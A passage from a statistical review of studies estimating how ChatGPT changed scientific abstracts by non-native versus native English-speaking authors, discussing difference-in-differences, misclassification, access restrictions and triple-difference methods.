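Author constants control for possible changes in who was publishing between 2021 and 2024. The gap is 0.020 with first-author constants and 0.018 with last-author constants, so most of it appears within the work of individual scientists. The overall rise is smaller too, at 0.066, perhaps because newcomers use more AI than people who were already publishing, though the sample also differs in other ways.

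Liu and colleagues also compared each scientist's highest estimated share before ChatGPT's release with their highest afterwards. They found that the increase for first authors was 0.021 smaller in English-speaking countries, after adjusting for subfield, career length, publications, citations and whether the scientist worked at a top-100 institution.

### Why the raw shares give a larger gap

Between 2021 and 2024, the raw shares rose by 0.155 in non-English-speaking countries and by 0.114 in English-speaking ones. The difference is 0.041, nearly twice the regression's 0.023, mainly because the raw figures compare the beginning of the data with the end, while the regression compares the average of 2021 and 2022 with the average of 2023 and 2024. Papers from early 2023, when few authors had started using ChatGPT, lower the later average.

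A linear rise in AI use is enough to reproduce the regression's numbers. If use starts at zero in January 2023 and grows at a constant rate for two years, its average over those years is half its final level.

| | Rise by the end of 2024 | Half of it | Rise in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English-speaking countries | 0.155 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| English-speaking countries | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.055 |
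| Difference | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.023 |

The fit is close, given that the regression also includes controls and that adoption surely didn't follow a straight line. Both gaps are valid. The groups had diverged by 0.041 by the end, and the divergence averaged 0.023 over two years in which it was still growing.

The size of such an estimate therefore depends on when the data end. On the same straight line, a study ending in December 2023 would have found a gap of about 0.010. Two studies with different end dates can report quite different coefficients even if the underlying trend is the same.

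### Percentage points or percentages

The share rose by 15.5 percentage points in non-English-speaking countries (from 0.038 to 0.193) and by 11.4 points in English-speaking ones (from 0.057 to 0.171), so the rise was about a third larger in the first group. The gap is wider in growth rates, at 408 per cent against 200 per cent, because the non-English-speaking countries started from a lower share.

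Growth rates are a poor choice here because they divide by the 2021 level, which is small and probably consists almost entirely of false positives. If 3 percentage points of every figure are false positives, subtracting them barely changes the rises but greatly changes the growth rates.

| | Non-English-speaking | English-speaking | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in percentage points | 15.5 | 11.4 | 4.1 points more |
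| Growth, raw figures | 408% | 200% | 2.0 times as much |
| Growth, after subtracting 3 points from each figure | 1,938% | 422% | 4.6 times as much |

If all of the 2021 level is false positives, true AI use grew from zero and its growth rate is undefined. A low measured growth rate in English-speaking countries may then mean only that the method misclassifies more of their human-written sentences as AI-written. Using logarithms has the same problem. Some papers are also likely to have an estimated share of exactly zero, which has no logarithm, so a regression on logs would have to drop them or add an arbitrary number to every paper's share.

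Correcting for false positives affects the rise in percentage points much less. Dividing each group's rise by its sensitivity, taken as one minus the starting level, changes the gap between the groups only from 0.041 to 0.040.

The direction of the gap, at least, does not depend on the scale. Papers from non-English-speaking countries started below the others and ended above them, so any scale that keeps the shares in order, including a logarithmic one, shows a larger rise for them. If they had stayed below, the direction could have depended on the scale. For example, had their share risen from 0.038 to only 0.150, the increase would have been 11.2 percentage points, against 11.4 in English-speaking countries, but 295 per cent, against 200. A researcher could then have reported either group as the faster adopter. The direction could still be wrong if the method is more sensitive to AI text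 from one group than from the other, because that amounts to using a different scale for each.

### Which countries count as English-speaking

Liu and colleagues call a country English-speaking if at least 20 per cent of its population speaks English. The language data come from GeoDist, a database that Mayer and Zignago (2011) describe in *Notes on CEPII's Distances Measures*. Its main purpose is to help economists explain trade between countries, for which a shared language is one of several useful variables. The 20 per cent threshold is reasonable for studying trade, but it is less informative about how well a country's researchers know English.

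The resulting list includes the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, but also South Korea, Egypt, India, Pakistan, Israel, Jordan and Lebanon. The Netherlands and Germany are in the other group. A literal reading of the rule probably wouldn't include South Korea and exclude the Netherlands, since most Dutch adults speak English. The countries on the list also differ greatly from each other. Many Indian scientists did their whole degree in English, which is less common in South Korea.

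These choices probably make the reported gap too small. Suppose that a quarter of the papers in the English-speaking group come from countries like South Korea and Egypt, and that AI use rose there by 0.078, as in the non-English-speaking group. AI use in the remaining papers must then have risen by 0.047 to give the group's average of 0.055, and the gap between those papers and the non-English-speaking group would be 0.031. Moving the Netherlands to the English-speaking group would also widen the gap, because its AI share rose by 0.035, less than that group's average. The size of the effect depends on how many papers each country contributes and how fast its AI share rose. Rerunning the regression without the countries whose classification is doubtful would be a simple check.

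### When wrong labels shrink the gap

Even with a better list, the country where authors work would not reliably show their native language. Liu and colleagues state that their classification describes the national environment, not the person, so this uncertainty matters only when readers treat the result as a comparison of native and non-native speakers.

Let u be the fraction of authors in English-speaking countries who are not native speakers, and v the fraction of authors elsewhere who are. If native speakers' AI use rises by the same amount wherever they work, and non-native speakers' use does too, then

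measured gap = (1 − u − v) × true gap between non-native and native speakers.

Mixing the groups makes them look more alike. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.05, the measured gap is 65 per cent of the true one, so a measured gap of 0.023 would correspond to a true gap of 0.035. The measured gap has the correct sign as long as u + v is less than one.

Negi and Negi (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment*, show that the difference in underlying trends between the mislabelled groups equals the difference between the true groups times the same factor, (1 − u − v). So if native and non-native speakers have parallel trends, the country groups do too. This result requires the labelling errors to be what economists call non-differential, meaning that mislabelled people would have followed the same trend, on average, as correctly labelled people in their true group.

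The errors in these data may well be differential. A Chinese biologist who found a job in California probably writes better English than the average colleague in China, and can ask native-speaking colleagues for help. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (Denteh and Kédagni, 2022) shows how such errors can distort the DiD in the usual case, in which only one group receives the treatment. If the groups as labelled have parallel trends, the DiD equals a weighted effect on treated people with the right label minus a weighted effect on treated people whom the researcher mistakenly put in the comparison group. The DiD can therefore be negative even if the treatment helps everybody who gets it.

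Their result applies here if "effect" means how much more a non-native speaker's AI share rose than a native speaker's. In the invented cases below, 30 per cent of authors in English-speaking countries and all authors elsewhere are non-native speakers. The measured gap is the first column minus 0.3 times the second.

| Extra rise, non-native speakers in non-English-speaking countries | Extra rise, non-native speakers in English-speaking countries | Measured gap |
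|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.036 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.010 |

The top row is the familiar case in which errors shrink the gap. In the middle row, the measured gap is larger than the extra rise in either group of non-native speakers. This could happen if those who move abroad write unusually good English, or if they avoid ChatGPT more than native speakers do because they fear suspicion. In the bottom row, the sign reverses, but only because non-native speakers in English-speaking countries take up AI far more than those who stayed at home. That seems unlikely, so an exaggerated gap is a more realistic worry than a reversed one. Liu and colleagues expect the error to shrink their gap if non-native speakers in English-speaking countries use AI more than their native colleagues, but they can't tell by how much.

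Denteh and Kédagni recommend that researchers report the ordinary estimate alongside a range of results for plausible error rates. If errors are non-differential and everyone misclassified is a non-native speaker in an English-speaking country, the estimate of 0.023 would rise to 0.026 at an error rate of 10 per cent, 0.033 at 30 per cent and 0.046 at 50 per cent.

### Names and English proficiency

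To check the labels, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using labels from a different source. They used name2nat, a program that predicts nationality from a name, and assigned each author the most likely nationality. The pattern was similar.

Names and workplaces misclassify different people. The biologist in California counts as English-speaking by workplace and probably as Chinese by name. A colleague who grew up in San Francisco but whose grandparents came from China is classified correctly by workplace but perhaps wrongly by name. If both methods give the same result, it is therefore less likely that one particular kind of error produced it. But most people in China have Chinese names and most people called Smith work in English-speaking countries, so the two checks largely compare the same people. Nationality doesn't determine native language either, and if researchers apply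 the same list of countries, authors the program identifies as Indian or Pakistani are again counted as English-speaking.

Denteh and Kédagni also offer a method that combines several imperfect classifications. It gives a range for the true effect without requiring a guess at the error rates, provided that the classifications have different error rates and that which classification is used is unrelated to people's true group or their outcomes. Workplace and name could serve as two such classifications, but a researcher would have to argue that both conditions hold.

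Another check replaces the two-way split with countries' scores on the English Proficiency Index, which ranks countries by how well adults do on a standard English test. The estimated AI share tended to rise more in countries with lower 2024 scores (correlation −0.652). A straight line through the countries would account for about 43 per cent of the variation in their rises (0.652 squared). Liu and colleagues left out countries without a score and those where English is the only official language, so the relationship does not come from the contrast between, say, the United States and China. It also does not depend on the 20 per cent cutoff used for the two-way split.

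The correlation is good evidence that the main result isn't just due to which countries were on the list, but weaker evidence about why the countries differ. People choose to take the test, so the scores may not represent a country's adults, let alone its scientists. Countries with high scores also tend to be rich, with well-funded universities that can pay for human editors. And a pattern across countries need not hold within them. Average use of ChatGPT could rise most in countries where average English is weakest, even if the heaviest users in every country are the scientists who already write the best English, perhaps because they read about new tools sooner.

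Liu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT is more useful to people who face a language barrier, but they present this as an interpretation, not an established cause. They add that surveys, interviews and experiments could examine motives more directly.

### Countries without official access

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in several countries where little English is spoken, including China, Russia and Iran. Early users also needed a phone number and an IP address from a permitted country. If these barriers had worked, the non-English-speaking group would have contained many authors who were hardly affected by the release, including those in China.

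Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether restrictions on access to ChatGPT worked. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. They then applied the classifier to abstracts from three preprint servers: bioRxiv for biology, medRxiv for medicine, and arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing. By August 2023, it flagged 22.3 per cent of preprints from China and 11.1 per cent of those from countries with access to ChatGPT. These are fractions of abstracts, so they are not comparable with Liu and colleagues' estimates, which are fractions of sentences.

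Bao and colleagues' main regressions use only preprints from after ChatGPT's release. They compare papers on which no author had legal access to ChatGPT with the rest, adjusting for month and subject. These regressions compare levels, but the paper also reports the flagged shares from before the release, so readers can compute a rough DiD by subtracting the earlier gap from the later one. The first ten weeks after the release are especially interesting because ChatGPT had no major public competitor then.

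| Gap between countries without and with access | bioRxiv and medRxiv | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.003 | −0.017 |
| First ten weeks, regression (standard error) | 0.000 (0.009) | −0.021 (0.013) |
| Release to March 2024, regression (standard error) | 0.079 (0.007) | 0.022 (0.008) |
| Rough DiD, first ten weeks | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Rough DiD, release to March 2024 | 0.076 | 0.039 |

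Over the whole period, both calculations show more use where ChatGPT was prohibited, but in the first ten weeks they show practically no difference. When Bao and colleagues instead classify arXiv papers by the first or last author's country, use in the first ten weeks is significantly lower without access, by 0.025 and 0.029 respectively. More than half of that gap probably existed before ChatGPT, so it is only weak evidence that the restrictions worked at first. Ten weeks is also a short time to write and post a paper, so the early data could not have shown much either way.

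The study leaves little doubt that scientists got around the restrictions. People in China could buy approved accounts and foreign phone numbers, or connect through intermediary servers. The gap also appeared before 31 August 2023, when Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the Chinese public, so legal domestic tools do not explain how it began.

It is harder to tell whether the restrictions reduced use, because Chinese scientists might have used ChatGPT even more without them. To address this, Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, assuming that scientists there need similar help with English. Use was again higher in countries without access, by 0.022 (standard error 0.008). But more than 80 per cent of the preprints from countries without access come from China, so this is largely a comparison of China with its neighbours. If Chinese scientists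 face stronger pressure to publish in English than those in Japan or South Korea, the restrictions could have cut their use considerably and still left it higher. The data support the claim that the restrictions did not prevent use, but not that they had no effect.

If the restrictions kept some people from using ChatGPT, the rise in the AI share in the non-English-speaking group and the gap of 0.023 are both smaller than they would have been with open access.

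Both language groups also include places without official access to ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues list Hong Kong, Egypt and Cameroon among the places without access, and note that English is not the main language in any country on their list. Liu and colleagues, however, count all three as English-speaking. Egypt and Cameroon gained access in November 2023, almost halfway through Liu and colleagues' post-release period. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* now includes both, but still omits China, Hong Kong and Russia.

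## Comparing the writing style of native and non-native English speakers

The estimated AI share does not show whether prose became clearer, simpler or more correct, so several studies compare changes in style itself.

### Grammarly scores in physics

Xu and colleagues took arXiv abstracts from two areas of condensed matter physics (statistical mechanics and disordered systems). They chose first authors who posted a paper in the six months after ChatGPT's release and collected their papers back to January 2020. After removing the highest and lowest 1 per cent of Grammarly scores, they had 1,869 abstracts by 501 authors in 32 countries. The table shows how much more the scores rose among authors in non-English-speaking countries than among those in English-speaking countries, in regressions with author and year fixed effects.

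| Controls | Extra rise (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05 |
| Co-authors, subfield, publication status, number of papers | 1.04 |
| The same, plus number of words in the abstract | 0.71 |
| The same, plus average word and sentence length | 0.81 |

These effects are small, about a tenth of the standard deviation of 8.30 points. The estimate falls most when the regression controls for word count. That control is questionable because ChatGPT may itself change the length of abstracts. Each extra word is associated with a score 0.03 points lower, so if ChatGPT raises scores partly by cutting words, the control removes that part of its effect. Therefore, 1.04 is the better estimate of the whole differential effect.

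Grammarly also flagged about one fewer writing issue per abstract for non-native speakers, relative to the change among native speakers. The average was 8.4 issues per abstract. This is the most plausible result, since correcting grammar is an obvious use of ChatGPT.

One robustness check fits less well with an effect of ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues dropped the abstracts from December 2022, in case physicists were slow to adopt ChatGPT. Few papers posted that month could have been written with it, so the estimate should have risen, but it fell from 0.81 to 0.71, and from 1.05 to 0.76 without controls. They conclude that physicists adopted ChatGPT immediately, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

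They also compared each language family separately with the English-speaking group.

| First author's language, inferred from workplace | Authors | Extra rise | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 194 | 0.81 | 2.91 |
| Germanic, other than English | 101 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Slavic, Greek and other Indo-European | 27 | 1.45 | 0.61 |
| Finnish or Hungarian | 9 | 6.86 | 3.42 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that writing improved among Romance speakers but not among Germanic speakers, who may need less help because their languages resemble English. Their table doesn't support this, even if the reported standard errors are right. The estimate for Germanic speakers is slightly larger than the one for Romance speakers, but less precise. The striking estimate for Finnish and Hungarian speakers is based on nine people.

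### All-Chinese and all-English teams

*Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study. It covers 21.36 million OpenAlex abstracts dated January 2020 to November 2024, with 21 measures computed for each. Seven are lexical, such as word length, variety of vocabulary and the share of nouns. Fourteen are syntactic, such as sentence length and the number of dependent clauses. In 2024, lexical complexity rose sharply and syntactic complexity fell across all 26 research fields.

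To find out whether non-native speakers changed more, they compared two narrow groups. In one, every author has a Chinese name and works in China (2.47 million papers). In the other, every author has an English name and works in the United States or Britain (331,000 papers). Together these make up 13 per cent of the abstracts. The main regression is

Y = β(Chinese × 2024) + γ · Chinese + controls + year constants + journal constants + error,

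where Y is one of the 21 measures and 2024 is the only treated year. A second version replaces the journal constants with constants for first authors. The controls are citations, number of authors, open-access status and number of sentences.

Word length shows the clearest result. Relative to the English-named teams, the average word in Chinese teams' abstracts grew by 0.094 characters with journal constants, 0.114 with author constants and 0.097 with both, or about one extra letter in every ten words. Lin and colleagues describe the increase as roughly half a letter per word, which is about five times too high. The shares of nouns, verbs and adjectives also rose, while sentences and clauses became shorter and dependent clauses rarer. The change in vocabulary variety did not differ significantly between the two groups.

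Lin and colleagues then repeated the comparison for teams from seven other countries. Japanese and Korean teams changed about as much as Chinese ones, Indian and Italian teams changed less, and German and French teams showed little or no consistent difference from the English-named group. They relate this pattern to how far each language is from English. Russian teams are an exception, since they changed as little as German ones although Russian is less like English than Italian is. Differences in countries' mix of fields, access to AI and how strongly their universities reward publishing in English could also explain part of the pattern.

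### What pure groups gain and lose

Requiring every author's name and workplace to agree makes the labels more reliable. Ethnicseer, the program Lin and colleagues used to sort names into 12 groups, is right about 85 per cent of the time. This requirement excludes authors whose name and workplace disagree, as well as teams in which native and non-native speakers edit each other's prose.

Treating only teams whose members all have English names as native speakers means comparing very different kinds of research. American and British science is so international that these teams are usually tiny.

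| | Chinese group | English-named group |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 5.53 | 1.74 |
| Papers in social sciences | 11% | 59% |
| Papers in physical sciences | 69% | 28% |
| Papers from 2024 | 17% | 12% |

At least half of the papers in the English-named group have a single author. The study therefore largely compares Chinese teams in physics and engineering with individual British and American social scientists.

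Fields that change at different speeds can create a gap between the two groups, as journals can in the biomedical data. Suppose average word length rises by 0.15 characters in the natural and health sciences and by 0.05 in the social sciences, whatever the author's language. Given the field shares in the table, the average would rise by about 0.139 in the Chinese group and 0.091 in the English-named group. The DiD would be 0.048, half the reported estimate, even though native and non-native speakers in the same field changed equally.

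Lin and colleagues can largely rule out this version of the problem, because they also estimated the regression within each broad domain. The extra growth in word length was 0.074 in the health sciences, 0.110 in the physical sciences, 0.134 in the life sciences and 0.150 in the social sciences. Differences between narrower fields or in team size could still matter. Journal constants don't rule out these explanations, because they don't vary by year, just as in the biomedical regressions.

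The makeup of the groups can also change over time. Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, examined all 109,393 research articles that PLOS ONE published between 2019 and 2025. The number of articles with first authors in native English-speaking countries fell from 4,796 in 2022 to 3,653 in 2025. The table shows the figures for the other groups. Length is not quite the same as style, but the figures are detailed enough to show how a changing mix of articles can affect comparisons between groups.

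| First author's region, excluding native English-speaking countries | Articles, 2022 | Articles, 2025 | Average words, 2022 | Average words, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 5,452 | 8,273 | 6,347 | 7,090 |
| Europe | 3,293 | 2,511 | 7,303 | 7,860 |
| Africa | 1,312 | 1,227 | 6,033 | 6,929 |
| Americas | 715 | 709 | 6,951 | 7,255 |

Articles by non-native speakers grew by 593 words on average and those by native speakers by 388, so the DiD is 205 words. But Asian articles rose from about half of the non-native group to about two thirds, and because they are shorter than European ones, this pulled the group's average down. If each region had kept its 2022 share, the group's average would have risen by about 676 words and the DiD would have been 288. The changing mix therefore hid part of the growth, whereas a shift toward European articles would have exaggerated it.

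Ben-Zion and colleagues found that, among articles with a non-native first author, the share with a native English-speaking co-author fell from 17.8 to 12.2 per cent. ChatGPT could therefore affect which papers are counted in comparisons that exclude mixed teams. If a chemist in Wuhan used to write with an American colleague and now relies on ChatGPT instead, Lin and colleagues would exclude her earlier papers but include her new ones if all her co-authors are Chinese.

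With author constants, a first author who enters the data only in 2024 does not affect the estimate, because there is no earlier paper to compare with. The increase in word length is larger with author constants than with journal constants, so newcomers to the Chinese group probably did not cause it.

### Rewriting old abstracts

Lin and colleagues ran an experiment because a DiD alone cannot show that AI caused the change in style. They drew 1,000 abstracts by Chinese teams from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, asked GPT-4o to polish them without changing the meaning, and compared each abstract with its polished version. Both versions have the same authors, topic and journal, so these cannot explain any difference between them.

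Polishing produced longer words and simpler syntax, as in the real abstracts from 2024. The pattern held in two further samples of 1,000 abstracts, and with three other companies' models, four versions of ChatGPT and three differently worded instructions. It also appeared when the models polished abstracts by the English-named teams.

This gives the DiD a plausible mechanism. It doesn't show how much of the real change AI explains, because that also depends on how many authors use it. Let a be the share of a group's abstracts that AI has polished and d the average change in a polished abstract, with n for the Chinese group and e for the English-named one. If nothing else changed, then

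DiD = aₙdₙ − aₑdₑ.

If polishing adds 0.4 characters per word in both groups, AI use would have to be 25 percentage points higher in the Chinese group to produce a DiD of 0.1. If polishing adds 0.8 characters, a difference of 12.5 points is enough. Lin and colleagues tried to measure use with four AI detectors, but these flagged 14 per cent of polished abstracts and 13 per cent of human ones, so they barely distinguished between the two.

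The equation also helps explain why Chinese teams' writing changed more. They may use AI more often, or each use may change their text more. Lin and colleagues favour a third explanation, that models act on stable differences in how the groups write. But stable differences cancel out of a DiD, so they can only matter by making dₙ larger than dₑ. The experiment found that polishing changed the two groups' text by only slightly different amounts, so more frequent or heavier use is the simpler explanation.

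Another experiment suggests that d varies with what authors ask the model to do. In *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, Cong and Zhu (2025) studied 627,384 arXiv papers from 2021 to 2023 and had GPT-3.5 revise the abstracts under six instructions. Five had a single aim, such as clarity, formality or correct grammar, and the sixth was to revise the abstract comprehensively. They compared each abstract with its own revisions, using a regression with a constant for each article.

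| | Original | Clarity | Grammar | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 186 | 139 | 141 | 165 |
| Sentences | 6.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentences under 20 words | 25% | 29% | 26% | 23% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 14.9% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 15.8% |

Dividing the number of words by the number of sentences shows that the average sentence became shorter under all three instructions, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' findings. The share of adjectives and adverbs rose, which also agrees with their findings, although Cong and Zhu describe a decrease in their introduction. But short sentences became more common under one instruction and less common under another.

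Authors also don't seem to use AI quite as it was used in either experiment. GPT-3.5's revisions shortened abstracts by 11 to 25 per cent, yet Lin and colleagues found no significant change in the length of Chinese teams' abstracts relative to the English-named group. Authors may ask for lighter edits, restore sentences the model removed or use the model to translate a draft. An experiment in which a model rewrites a finished English abstract and nobody revises the result covers only some of the ways authors use AI.

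AI is also not the only possible cause of longer words and simpler sentences. In 375,000 abstracts from Nature, Science and PNAS, Lin and colleagues found that lexical complexity has risen since 1950 and syntactic complexity has declined since around the turn of the century. The suddenness of the change in 2024 is therefore stronger evidence of AI's influence than its direction is.

### Names and separate forecasts

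Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, studied 1,250,890 arXiv abstracts from January 2018 to November 2024. They used GPT-4o to label each of about a million authors as a native or non-native English speaker from the name alone. By these labels, 62,433 papers were by native speakers only, 817,580 by non-native speakers only and 370,877 by mixed teams.

Names are a better guide to ancestry than to native language. To check the labels, Dalaman and colleagues looked up where 100 of the authors had taken their first degree. By that standard, 6 of the 50 native labels and 5 of the 50 non-native labels were wrong. The standard is also imperfect, since it counts a student from Shanghai with a first degree from Melbourne as a native speaker.

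If these error rates are right and the errors are non-differential, the measured gap between native and non-native single authors is 1 − 0.12 − 0.10 = 78 per cent of the true gap. The chance of at least one wrong label rises with team size. If errors are independent, a three-author paper marked "all native" would have all three labels correct only 68 per cent of the time.

The study uses a Bayesian time-series model rather than a DiD. For each group, the model estimates the trend and seasonal pattern in weekly averages before ChatGPT's release and forecasts how they would have continued. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual average and this forecast. The table gives the effects for the last five weeks of data. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The other two measures estimate how many years of schooling a reader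 needs to understand the text.

| Measure | All native | Mixed | All non-native | Non-native minus native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Gunning Fog Index | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

This method estimates an effect for each group, but it needs a stronger assumption than a DiD. It attributes every departure from the old trend to ChatGPT, even one caused by a shock that affects both groups equally. Dalaman and colleagues tested their forecasts by pretending ChatGPT was released a year earlier and found only negligible effects. This supports forecasts one year ahead, but the figures in the table rely on forecasts almost two years ahead.

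The mix of fields could again distort the comparison. Computer science accounts for 53 per cent of the papers by non-native speakers and 37 per cent of those by native speakers, and its share of arXiv grew after ChatGPT's release. The type-token ratio also rose about twice as much in computer science as elsewhere. If the groups differed only in their mix of fields, the average rise would be 12 per cent larger among non-native speakers. The estimated rise is about three times as large, though the estimate for native speakers is too imprecise for that ratio to be reliable. The difference between the groups also remained when Dalaman and colleagues analysed computer science and the other fields separately.

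### Whether the estimates are lower bounds

Because native speakers may also use AI, the DiD estimates may be lower bounds on the effect of language models on Chinese authors. Lin and colleagues call them conservative lower bounds on the "differential" influence of language models, which isn't quite right, because that difference already accounts for native speakers' use.

If Dalaman and colleagues' forecasts are correct, AI changed non-native speakers' abstracts by 0.88 grades on the Automated Readability Index, but a DiD would estimate a change of only 0.32 grades. On the type-token ratio, it would estimate about two thirds of the effect. Both estimates would still be lower bounds on the effect of AI.

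The claim can still fail if trends are not parallel. For a measure that rises, such as word length,

DiD = effect on Chinese authors − effect on native speakers + trend gap,

where the trend gap is how much more the measure would have risen among Chinese authors without AI. The DiD is a lower bound on the effect on Chinese authors only if the effect on native speakers is at least as large as the trend gap. Take the estimate of 0.094 characters and suppose that AI lengthened native speakers' words by 0.05. With a trend gap of 0.03, the effect on Chinese authors is 0.114, and the bound holds. With a gap of 0.08 it is 0.064, and the bound fails.

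The rewriting experiment supports half of this argument. Polishing lengthens native speakers' words too, so the effect on them is probably positive, but the experiment provides no information about the trend gap. The estimates for word length and sentence length are probably lower bounds.

### Whether the groups now write more alike

Cong and Zhu also examine whether native and non-native authors' abstracts have become more similar. They count authors working in six English-speaking countries as native speakers, and use classifiers trained on the GPT-3.5 revisions to label each abstract as AI-revised or not. For each month and field, they average the word frequencies of each group's abstracts and compute the similarity between the two averages. After ChatGPT's release, similarity rose among abstracts labelled as AI-revised but not among the others. They call this a DiD but present only graphs,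 without an estimate or standard error.

The rise may partly be an artefact. Before ChatGPT's release, the classifier was wrong about nearly every abstract it labelled as AI-revised, so the groups from before and after the release contain different kinds of papers. The number of labelled abstracts also grew quickly, and averages of many abstracts resemble each other more than averages of a few.

The similarity between two averages rises with the number of abstracts in each, even if everyone's style stays the same, and in economics this effect could be large. The data contain about 104 economics papers a month in 2021. At its overall error rate of about 8 per cent, the classifier would label about 8 of them as AI-revised. By late 2023, it would label about 32 a month. If two individual abstracts have an average similarity of 0.4, two averages of 8 abstracts each have a similarity of about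 0.84, and two averages of 32 have about 0.96. The problem is smaller in large fields such as computer science. Drawing the same number of abstracts from every month would remove it.

### Where the measures conflict

Xu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Dalaman and colleagues all found that non-native speakers' writing changed more than native speakers' writing did, but their results conflict on whether it became easier to read. Xu and colleagues found that the Flesch reading ease score, on which higher numbers mean easier text, rose by 1.08 points more among non-native speakers. Dalaman and colleagues used the Automated Readability Index, on which higher numbers mean harder text, and found that it also rose more among non-native speakers.

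The physicists' result and the forecasts do not necessarily contradict each other. The physicists' data end in May 2023 and exclude Asia, while the forecasts describe late 2024 and cover many more computer scientists. The physicists' result is also small, about the effect of cutting one word from the average sentence.

A deeper problem is that readability formulas combine things that AI moves in opposite directions. The Automated Readability Index is

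4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

Lengthening the average word by 0.1 characters raises the readability score by 0.47 grades, and shortening the average sentence by one word lowers it by 0.5. An author whose abstracts changed in both ways would have almost the same score as before. Reporting word length and sentence length separately, as Lin and colleagues do, is more informative. Even these separate measures don't establish how readable an abstract is, because one with long words and short sentences may be easy for a specialist and hard for everyone else.

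Results on vocabulary also differ. Xu and colleagues found that non-native speakers used slightly fewer rare words, whereas Lin and colleagues found that non-native speakers used longer words, and interpreted these as more sophisticated. Both findings can be true because some long words, such as "additionally", are common.

Vocabulary variety rose more among non-native speakers in the studies by Xu et al. and Dalaman et al., but not in the one by Lin et al. Text length may explain part of this difference. The type-token ratio tends to rise as texts get shorter, because short texts repeat fewer words, while Lin et al. use a measure designed to be independent of length. However, Dalaman et al. got the same ranking of the three groups with a measure less sensitive to length, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

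Whether a larger change among non-native speakers brings the two groups closer together depends on where they started. In Dalaman and colleagues' data, native speakers had the more varied vocabulary before the release, so the larger rise among non-native speakers closed the gap. The groups' scores on the Gunning Fog Index also converged, but the gap on the Automated Readability Index widened. The gap in word length also widened in Lin and colleagues' data, where Chinese teams were about one percentile ahead of English-named teams in 2023 and seven percentiles ahead in 2024.

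## Triple differences across subgroups of authors

The country groups compared so far include both doctoral students and professors, at both famous and little-known universities. Liu and colleagues ask whether AI-assisted writing grew faster among the less established scientists, and whether the answer depends on the country. They use a triple difference (DDD), which is the DiD in one subgroup minus the DiD in another. Labour economists developed the method to remove bias, using people whom a new law did not affect. ChatGPT left no such group of scientists, so Liu and colleagues instead use the DDD to compare subgroups that were all exposed to it.

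### A law on maternity insurance

Gruber (1994), in *The Incidence of Mandated Maternity Benefits*, studied American state laws of the 1970s that required health insurance to cover childbirth as it covered comparable illnesses. Employers usually paid for this insurance, and he asked whether they recovered the cost by paying lower wages to the women most likely to use it. He compared married women aged 20 to 40 in Illinois, New Jersey and New York, where such laws took effect in 1976 or at the start of 1977, with similar women in five states without such a law.

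His control group was people over 40 and single men aged 20 to 40, whom the laws did not directly affect. The table gives average log hourly wages, in which a change of 0.01 means wages changed by about 1 per cent.

| | 1974–1975 | 1977–1978 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married women 20–40, states with the law | 1.547 | 1.513 | −0.034 |
| Married women 20–40, other states | 1.369 | 1.397 | +0.028 |
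| Control group, states with the law | 1.759 | 1.748 | −0.011 |
| Control group, other states | 1.630 | 1.627 | −0.003 |

The DiD for married women is −0.034 − 0.028 = −0.062, a relative fall in wages of about 6 per cent. Gruber thought this somewhat large, because he estimated that the insurance cost between 1 and 5 per cent of wages. The economies of the three states may have been doing worse for other reasons, in which case the control group's wages should have fallen there too. They did fall, by 0.008 relative to the other states. Subtracting this change gives a triple difference of −0.062 + 0.008 = −0.054.

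The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the second DiD has its own sampling error. The standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.026, so the estimate goes from nearly three standard errors below zero to about two.

### Two biases that cancel

Let g be the trend gap, meaning how much more wages would have changed in the states with the law than in the others if no state had passed it. It can differ between married women (w) and the control group (c). The law affects only the women, so

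DiD for women = effect + g_w,

DiD for the control group = g_c,

DDD = effect + (g_w − g_c).

The triple difference equals the effect if g_w = g_c, even if neither gap is zero. Olden and Møen (2022) explain in *The Triple Difference Estimator* that the method doesn't need parallel trends in both subgroups, contrary to a common belief, because the difference between two DiDs with the same bias is unbiased. Olden and Møen also found that articles in leading economics journals had largely relied on intuition for the method, without deriving or agreeing on its assumptions.

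The condition is a parallel trends assumption for a relative outcome. It requires that, without the law, the wage difference between married women and the control group would have changed by the same amount in both sets of states. A recession that lowers everybody's wages in New York by 3 per cent does not violate this assumption, but a recession that mainly closes firms where young married women work does, because it changes g_w and not g_c.

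The derivation also assumes that the law has no effect on the control group. Strezhnev (2023), in *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption*, calls a group known to be entirely unaffected a "placebo" stratum. Gruber noticed that this assumption could fail in his data. When he controlled for personal characteristics and industry, wages in the control group fell by 1.2 per cent in the states with the law. The cause could be a local downturn, which the triple difference should remove. Employers could also have spread the cost of the insurance over all their workers, in which case the triple difference subtracts part of the law's effect. Gruber considered this second explanation unlikely because the women's wages seemed to have absorbed the whole cost.

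### When the subgroups differ in other ways

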